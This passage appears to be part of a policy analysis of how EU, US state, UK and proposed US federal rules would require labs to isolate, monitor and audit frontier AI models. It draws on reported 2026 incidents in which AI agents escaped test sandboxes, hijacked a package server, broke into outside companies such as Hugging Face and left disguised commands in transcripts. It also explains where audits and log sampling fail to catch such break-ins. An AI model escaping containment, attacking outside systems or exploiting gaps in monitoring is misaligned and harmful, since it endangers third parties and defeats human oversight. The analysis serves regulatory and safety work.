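A Commission official read the Act differently, according to Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is being tested, but that the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

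The text partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development", a requirement that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the two articles can be reconciled. Article 55 may make a company that sells a model responsible for risks it created while developing it, yet not apply to a model that is never sold.

Article 2's exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. An agent that accidentally escapes a laboratory and reaches the internet doesn't fit that definition well.

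The defence is therefore weaker for models that developers already sold when they tested them, because the exemption, on its face, covers only testing before release. The Commission's case is hardest to make for OpenAI's internal research model, because OpenAI could argue that this model was never on the market. The Commission could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in the same attack.

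Under the official's reading, the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, so a developer could run a dangerous test behind a weak barrier without breaking any rule as long as the agent stayed inside. The Commission could examine the developer's precautions after an escape but couldn't require better ones beforehand. The Act would then work more like liability for accidents than a duty to prevent harm. No court has yet ruled on whether this reading is correct.

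### Logging duties for high-risk systems

The Act's clearest rules on logging and monitoring apply to a different group of products, high-risk AI systems. The Act classes systems this way mainly because of their use, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, or helping run critical infrastructure. Their technology can be simple or advanced.

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it to log events automatically throughout its life. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The supplier must also design the system so that a person can oversee and interrupt it. The organisation using it must assign this oversight to someone competent, monitor the system in operation, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious enough risk.

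These duties fill several gaps in Article 55 by requiring logs, setting how long they must be kept, and requiring someone to keep watch. But they include little on how quickly that person must notice a problem, and logs deleted after six months would have been gone before Anthropic found its January break-in.

The rules will also take effect later than planned. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as machinery. Both dates come from a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that, from December 2026, the same package also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

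Even when the duties apply, they won't cover most of the activity that caused trouble in 2026. The rules require logs and human oversight for listed uses, such as a bank letting an agent decide on loans. Laboratory cybersecurity exercises aren't listed, so the rules won't require either safeguard when a developer trains the same agent to break into practice networks.

### California's published frameworks

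California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to subjects including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures they take at those thresholds, their use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased weights.

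The list also covers catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Few laws anywhere address this directly. Under this provision, a model can count as dangerous before its developer sells it, a point the EU's research exemption leaves in doubt. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

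But the statute only requires developers to describe their approach and doesn't set a minimum for it. One company could promise to train agents only on machines without a network connection, another could promise to use "appropriate containment", and both would have addressed the subject. The state can seek penalties if a company breaks its promise, so the first company takes on far more legal risk, which gives developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

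Many companies adapted policies they had before the law existed, so their earlier commitments also matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these policies set capability thresholds and, when a model reaches one, call mainly for securing the weights and adding safeguards to released models. A framework built on that pattern could cover theft and misuse by customers thoroughly but include little about an agent in a test environment.

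It is also unclear when "internal use" begins. A developer that gives an unreleased agent to its own programmers is plainly using it, but one that trains the agent or runs it through a cybersecurity test could say it is only building or measuring it. A narrow reading would exclude most of the incidents of 2026. The purpose of the provision favours a wider reading, since a model can get around oversight in a test as easily as in office work.

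Under the statute, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model can count as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company might reasonably conclude that a poorly isolated coding test falls below this threshold and leave the test out of its assessment.

SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. SB 53 doesn't authorise any state office to test a model or examine a sandbox, so the attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation, the courts, and evidence from whistleblowers.

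### The case for trusting developers first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general design of SB 53. It argues that early rules may lock in poor methods because AI changes so quickly, while delay leaves the public exposed. It holds that the law addresses this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims.

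The events of summer 2026 support the first half of the argument, that a framework a company can revise quickly is better suited to surprises than a detailed rule. A detailed rule written in 2025 might have required only virtual machines, and OpenAI's agents broke out of virtual machines that summer.

The second half is less convincing, because California has so far given its officials few ways to check. They receive incident reports and summaries that the companies write, and the published frameworks may omit trade secrets and security details. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen the system for evaluating and assessing models, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

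Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who certifies and audits AI models. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill set rules for isolating or monitoring models. SB 813 could have improved isolation indirectly if certifying organisations had required it, but its protection from lawsuits would also have reduced the legal risk to a developer whose certified model escaped.

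### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that addresses risk from internal use. In practice, the two laws differ most on incident reporting and penalties. New York's new AI office, which sits within the state's financial regulator, could eventually develop more AI expertise than California's emergency services agency, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. The Act doesn't give the office a technical standard for sandboxes that it could enforce.

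Illinois' SB 315 also draws on California's approach but adds annual audits from 2028. This may be the most important difference between the state laws, because auditors would examine a developer's controls even without a complaint or an accident.

The value of the audits depends on what the auditor compares the controls with. An auditor who uses the developer's own framework can report that a filter doesn't match its published description, but not that a filter the framework never mentioned is missing. An annual check of the live system may also miss brief mistakes. The auditor will see a three-week misconfiguration only if the visit falls within those weeks, or if the developer keeps a history of its settings and the auditor reads it.

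### The UK's missing statute

The UK has no equivalent law. Ministers repeated a promise to place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" in the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. The government instead published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to help create a global standard at ETSI, and that work led to the European standard under which developers should limit an AI system's permissions.

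Developers in the UK have no specific legal duty to isolate a frontier model, publish a safety framework or admit an inspector. UK AISI tests models because companies agree to it. General laws on computer misuse, data protection and negligence apply, but they weren't written to deal with containing AI models. The main hacking offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and a developer's staff may not have known that an agent was inside another company's systems.

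### The badly configured barrier

Suppose a developer is training an unreleased agent behind a filter that should block all outside traffic, but an engineer's wrong setting leaves one route to the internet open for three weeks. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on what the agent does and what the developer has promised.

| What happens | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
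|---|---|---|
| The agent never finds the opening | Probably no breach, since the Commission says it won't apply the rules during testing | A breach only if the published framework promised a barrier that the developer didn't maintain |
| The agent breaks into a European company and nobody is hurt | Possibly a breach, if the Act applies and the developer failed to assess or reduce the risk | The same test, apart from any reporting duty |
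| The agent causes more than $1 billion in damage | A much stronger case for a breach, with the same dispute over the exemption | The same test, though the developer must also report the incident |

In Europe, the wrong setting isn't itself an offence, so the Commission would have to argue that a developer taking the risk seriously would have tested the filter, used a second barrier or noticed the traffic. If the developer had signed the Code, it would help the Commission's case, especially the measures on intrusion detection and response. The developer could answer that Article 2 exempts training, and that the Code's sandbox measure concerns theft of the weights, which never left.

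Under the state laws, the severity of the harm doesn't change whether the barrier was lawful. A developer that promised little and kept its promise could cause a disaster without breaching its framework, though it might still owe its victims compensation under ordinary negligence law. If the developer had promised a sealed environment, it could be in breach on the first day of the three weeks, even if it caused no harm.

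From 2028, Illinois' audits could make such a breach easier to find, but only if the auditor examines the settings or their history. In the UK, the mistake would not break any law on frontier AI, regardless of what the agent did.

Under SB 53, the legal effect of a company's promise depends on where the company makes it. OpenAI announced in October that it trains frontier models without live internet access. If that restriction were part of the framework OpenAI publishes under the law, an engineer who enabled access by mistake could put the company in breach. If it appeared only in a company announcement, the same mistake would not breach the framework. The state would then have to show that the announcement was a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the law's good-faith exception would probably cover an engineer's honest mistake.

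## Federal rules proposed in the United States

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so no federal statute specifically requires a developer to isolate or monitor its models. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies and has given developers until the end of December to hire outside auditors. Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules, including government approval before a model's release. Several proposals apply only when a company releases a model or puts it to use, but the summer's incidents happened in tests.

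### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

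Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Even with a deadline for hiring an auditor, the accord's broad terms would allow an audit that examines who approves risky decisions but never tests whether a sandbox can reach the internet. To assess isolation usefully, the auditor would need a contract that covers the network settings and the records of past runs and permits attacks on the barriers.

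A developer that misses the deadline breaks no law, but the government can pressure it in other ways. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer can't know whether failing to hire an auditor would lead to a similar order.

The June executive order on advanced AI directs agencies to create a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

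Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that voluntary rules can't last because companies that prioritise safety risk falling behind those that don't. Isolating a model, for example, slows the company's research and mostly benefits outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' internet access only after those models had attacked other companies.

### The main proposals compared

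Hashim and colleagues single out three bills as serious attempts to regulate frontier AI. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

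Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The table compares it with the three bills. The FRONTIER entries come mainly from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the SAFE and MONITOR entries come from Hashim and colleagues. The entries for Anthropic's draft come from a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and from Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

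| Proposal | Closest provision on isolation or monitoring | Stage | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Sanction | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside review of "risk-monitoring" | Internal use and release | Commerce, for company frameworks and verifiers | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day; emergency suspension | Overridden in three areas in July; kept in the November revision |
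| SAFE AI Act draft | Human oversight at a level the agency specifies | Before internal or external deployment | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce can block release; liability to third parties | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Depends on the conditions for approval | Before release | A new regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Kept |
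| Anthropic's draft | Provisions on security and containment failure | Regular reviews of the developer and its models | Mostly the developer | Registered evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge can halt a model | Some overridden |

### How FRONTIER's checks would work

FRONTIER's July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as California's. Their developers would all have to report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

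The auditor would report whether the developer had followed its own framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The verification organisation could object to a missing network filter even if the framework never mentioned one. It would have to report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before Commerce sees the report.

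The bill lists nine subjects that a framework must cover. They include protecting unreleased weights from theft and responding to incidents, but not isolating a model during training or tests. The July text refers to monitoring mainly as the "risk-monitoring" that verification organisations must assess, a term it doesn't define. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements must cover the nine subjects "at a minimum", so the under secretary could probably add isolation but would not have to.

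The penalties would make breaking a written promise more expensive than it is in California. Each day of a violation would count separately and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. If a large developer's framework promised a sealed test environment and a wrong setting left it open for three weeks, the maximum penalty would be $21 million. That is about 0.4% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue at which the top tier begins, so the loss of reputation might matter more to the largest companies.

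The bill's test for adequacy is less suited to isolation. It considers catastrophic risk sufficiently reduced when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a weak sandbox, even one that would be easy to fix. A verification organisation should also ask whether the developer could reduce the risk further without losing much of the benefit.

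FRONTIER would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, but only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk by the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as California's law. A missing network filter would rarely meet those thresholds before an agent had escaped. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools to close such gaps earlier.

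Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would still set no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

### Review before release

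The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government safety standards before deployment. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also limit how quickly a developer increases its models' capabilities and require the developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". For example, CAISI could require that someone with authority to stop a run is on duty whenever an agent is working.

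Testing before internal deployment would catch problems earlier than testing before public release, but it might still come too late, because a developer could argue that a test like OpenAI's in July isn't deployment. An evaluator already working inside the company might notice a badly isolated test anyway. To be sure of covering such tests, the draft would need to specify when its safety standards begin to apply to a model in development.

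The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to isolate their tests without requiring a particular sandbox. A victim would still have to discover the attack and trace it to the developer, and two of the organisations attacked in Anthropic's tests had not noticed the attacks.

MONITOR would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would at least give developers a procedure they could plan for. But a release licence would not by itself have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

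The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, takes a similar approach. Developers would give the NSA access to a model and to information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

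The NSA would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Its findings would show how dangerous an escaped model could be, but not whether the developer's barriers could prevent an escape.

### Bills on shutdown and agents

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

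The bill probably would not have covered that attack. It applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The exclusion for testing is reasonable because developers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it. The bill could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and drop it once an agent reaches an outsider's system.

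The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill from Gottheimer and Lawler, deals more directly with monitoring. It would have NIST develop guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether this falls within accepted uses, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The guidelines would also call for several layers of security, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill focuses on organisations that use agents, so it would add little to the rules for test environments, but it could speed up NIST's work on agents, much of which has no deadline.

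The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems in general can develop new models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. CAISI would not monitor individual agents for actions outside their tasks.

Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework focuses on incident reports. Developers would have to promptly report loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards, among other incidents. If "failure" includes a broken network filter that no agent has exploited yet, the government would learn of it in time to prevent an attack. FRONTIER's July text also requires reports of "loss of control" but doesn't define the term, so developers could disagree about whether a break-in at an internal server qualifies.

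A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence rather than regulate how developers contain it. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation and the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Models showed the first ability during the summer, but the definition has other criteria too, so a model that escaped from a sandbox would not necessarily be banned. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from AI risks.

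### Anthropic's draft

Hashim is very critical of Anthropic's draft but says it has better provisions on company security than FRONTIER and includes ways to handle containment failure. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about any imminent risk they found of the kinds listed in the draft. But evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

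The government would also find it hard to suspend a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds as in FRONTIER. The judge would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems within hours, so a court order could easily have come too late.

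There is a reasonable argument for these limits. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock as saying that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to restrict emergency powers that a president could turn against a company he disliked. The risk is real for Anthropic, which the administration banned from the Pentagon in February. thezvi thinks the company has put its own protection ahead of safety. A compromise that let Commerce order a short suspension immediately, but required a judge to review it within days, could allow fast enough action while protecting against abuse.

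Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Controls in the statute or in agency rules

Congress could write particular controls into a statute, such as a network allowlist and a deadline for reading logs. Developers would know what they had to do, and a future administration could not quietly drop the requirement. But Congress would have to pass another law whenever a control became outdated. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules won't work because AI changes too quickly. Fathom proposes licensing competing verification organisations that can improve their methods, and letting the government revoke the licence of any whose work proves inadequate.

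FRONTIER largely follows this approach and requires its under secretary to review the framework rules at least once a year. However, the July text lets the under secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the agency could not bring that model under the law.

The July text would give the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verification organisation. Regular outside assessments might therefore start 18 months or more after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues criticise SAFE for delaying most of its measures by 18 months, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. By comparison, OpenAI changed its isolation rules several times in the four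 months after July.

An agency also needs enough staff and independence to use its powers. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but CAISI has also had a small budget and no permanent leader. Anthropic's draft avoids relying on an agency by never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Stronger rules would then have to come mainly from Congress, and the draft would also override some of the state laws that might have provided them.

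Ideally, the statute would set developers' duties and agency rules would set the technical details. Congress could require developers to prevent models in training or testing from reaching outside systems without authorisation, to review the records of each run, and to stop a run when a barrier fails. An agency could set the minimum strength of each barrier and the time allowed for each review, and change both as models improve. The duties would apply even before the agency finished its rules. Developers would object that they couldn't know exactly how to comply, but they could refer to the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA in the meantime.

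Liability laws avoid this choice because they don't have to specify a control. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act. Both would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A rule that makes a company pay for the damage can stay the same when sandboxes change. But it works poorly for attacks that nobody notices or that cause little provable loss, so it can't replace a duty to check the barriers beforehand.

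### Cost and capture

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors limit its burden by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, this lets smaller innovators spend their time on new technology instead of paperwork. But a small company can also run a capable agent in a poorly isolated test. A few basic duties, such as checking that the network is closed before a cybersecurity test, would add little work and could apply to every frontier developer.

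A shortage of qualified assessors could be a more serious problem. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece from the newsletter amuse on X, compares this to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. A new company might run out of money while waiting. Under FRONTIER's July text, companies would not need a licensed verification organisation until they were very large, so the risk is greater for a company approaching that size than for a start-up. The July text would also require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report on the verification market every year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

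Capture occurs when regulated companies gain influence over their regulators or assessors. The newsletter cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in FRONTIER. That alone doesn't show that the provisions are weak, because a company may have good reasons to prefer one national rule to several state ones. The clearer danger is that developers choose and pay the people who assess them. FRONTIER bars financial ties between a developer and its annual auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result, but an auditor might still be lenient with a client to keep its business the next year. Having the regulator assign auditors would reduce this pressure, though developers would have less say over who sees their secrets.

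### State laws

The July version of FRONTIER would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In June, when the bill was still part of a larger draft, the Institute for Law & AI asked for narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers.

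Trahan's November revision would instead create a federal minimum. States could keep more protective laws, but the federal rules would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. This isn't always obvious. One law might require yearly audits, while another requires developers to read the records of every cybersecurity test within 30 days, and each protects against failures that the other could miss. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would let both requirements stand.

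The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC says the commission has no authority to do this.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Both majorities are below the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, so a bill would need either his signature or substantial Republican support.

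Some Republicans support these bills. Maloy is a sponsor of SAFE, and Moran co-sponsors the Kill Switch Act. Obernolte co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act but had not signed on to Trahan's revision by early December. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI failures.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Sponsors of the AI bills would also have to go through several committees. The current House sent FRONTIER to Energy and Commerce, the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and the American AI Security Act to Intelligence as well as Energy and Commerce. Some Democrats have suggested a special committee on AI, but several incoming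 committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

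## Ways to check that the controls are in place

Most of these laws and bills depend on someone outside the company to confirm that its controls exist and work. This outside checker might read the company's documents, inspect its settings and logs, test its barriers by attacking them, work in its offices or collect signed evidence from its machines. A checker who only reads documents has to trust the company on nearly everything. Signed evidence from the hardware leaves much less to trust, but collecting it requires far more access and money.

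In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance, which show how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The costs are the group's rough estimates, and the last column gives the group's view in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Company statements, interviews and tests of the model over a few weeks or months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
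| Moderate | Mainly direct evidence, such as samples of logs, gathered over months | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Access to any system or decision over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Signed evidence from hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

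The group recommends limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It expects auditors to detect basic failures of security controls only at the moderate level or above, and a test network left open by mistake is one such failure.

### Documents and safety cases

The simplest check is to ask the developer. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. To check isolation, an auditor could ask for network diagrams, security policies and contracts with testing firms. The European Commission can demand such documents by law. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes requirements that outside partners must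 meet before they run the company's unreleased models without cyber safeguards. An auditor could ask for proof that each partner met them.

Documents establish what a company has decided and who is responsible for it. They also commit the company to statements that someone can later prove false. But they are almost useless for catching honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that the test machines could not reach the internet. If an auditor had asked about this in June, the company would probably have said the same and believed it.

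A safety case is a more demanding kind of document. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The safety case for a cybersecurity test might begin with the claim that no agent in the test can harm an outsider, then break this down into four smaller claims:

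- The package server is the only way out of the sandbox.
- Attackers as skilled as the agent have failed to get through that server.
- A monitor would notice an agent that did get through.
- Someone would stop the run before the agent did any damage.

Each claim needs its own evidence, so a checker can look for the weakest claim instead of judging the whole argument at once. At least the second and third claims would have failed for OpenAI's July test, because agents had already taken over the package server once and the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running.

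On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

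*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes several internal checks in the proposal. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, the company immediately starts a prepared plan to pause the affected training.

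The dissent report is a good idea, but its author and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the training to go ahead. The auditors' access is the most valuable part for outsiders. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

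Nobody has yet settled how good a safety case must be. OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require each developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company left open where the first threshold would be and what a developer would have to do to pass. An auditor can still judge whether the evidence supports a claim such as "a monitor would notice within 30 minutes", but someone else has to decide whether 30 minutes is fast enough.

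### Inspecting configurations and logs

An inspector receives the settings themselves, including firewall rules, account permissions and machine images, along with network logs and transcripts, and can use them to compare a company's practice with its policy. If the policy forbids outside traffic and the network log contains a connection to an unknown server, either the company isn't following its policy or the log is inaccurate. At the moderate level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described.

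A barrier's settings record what it should do, which can differ from what it does. The rules for OpenAI's package server allowed it to fetch packages from outside, so an inspector who checked only the rules would have had no reason to object and would have missed the unknown flaw in the server's software.

Logs may be incomplete, or the agent may have interfered with them. The disguised commands that METR found in July's transcripts were obvious small tests, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

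An inspector also needs to know whether the company has handed over all the relevant records. METR and Redwood Research tested this during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack by comparing two separate sets of records, the messages that agents left on the shared board and the transcripts of individual agents. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity, though small parts of many transcripts were missing.

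Other auditors could copy this method. For example, they could pick 100 connections at random from a router's log and ask the company for the transcript of the run that made each one. If the company produces all 100, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the logged connections lack a transcript. The test works only if the two sets of records come from different systems, because a fault that deletes an event from both would leave no mismatch.

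### What a random sample would have found

Inspectors can rarely read everything, so they often take a random sample. This works poorly for rare events. In Anthropic's July review, for example, only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. These six count as three incidents because four of them hit the same company.

Suppose an auditor had read 1,000 of these 141,006 runs at random. Each run would have had about a 0.7% chance of being in the sample. If *k* runs contain a break-in, the chance of catching at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − 0.0071)*ᵏ*. The table gives this chance for the six actual runs, and for the three there would have been if each incident had involved only one run.

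| | 3 runs with a break-in | 6 runs with a break-in (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one | About 89,000 | About 55,400 |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding all three incidents | About 138,600 | About 137,400 |

An auditor who read 1,000 transcripts would therefore have had about a 96% chance of finding nothing. Reading 55,400 at half an hour each would take one person about 14 years full-time. The repeated attacks on one company make it easier to find at least one break-in but hardly help to find all three incidents, because the other two involved only one run each.

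Finding no break-ins in a sample of runs is a poor basis for trusting the sandbox. If an auditor reads 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, and finds none, the full set could still contain up to about 420 break-ins, at 95% confidence.

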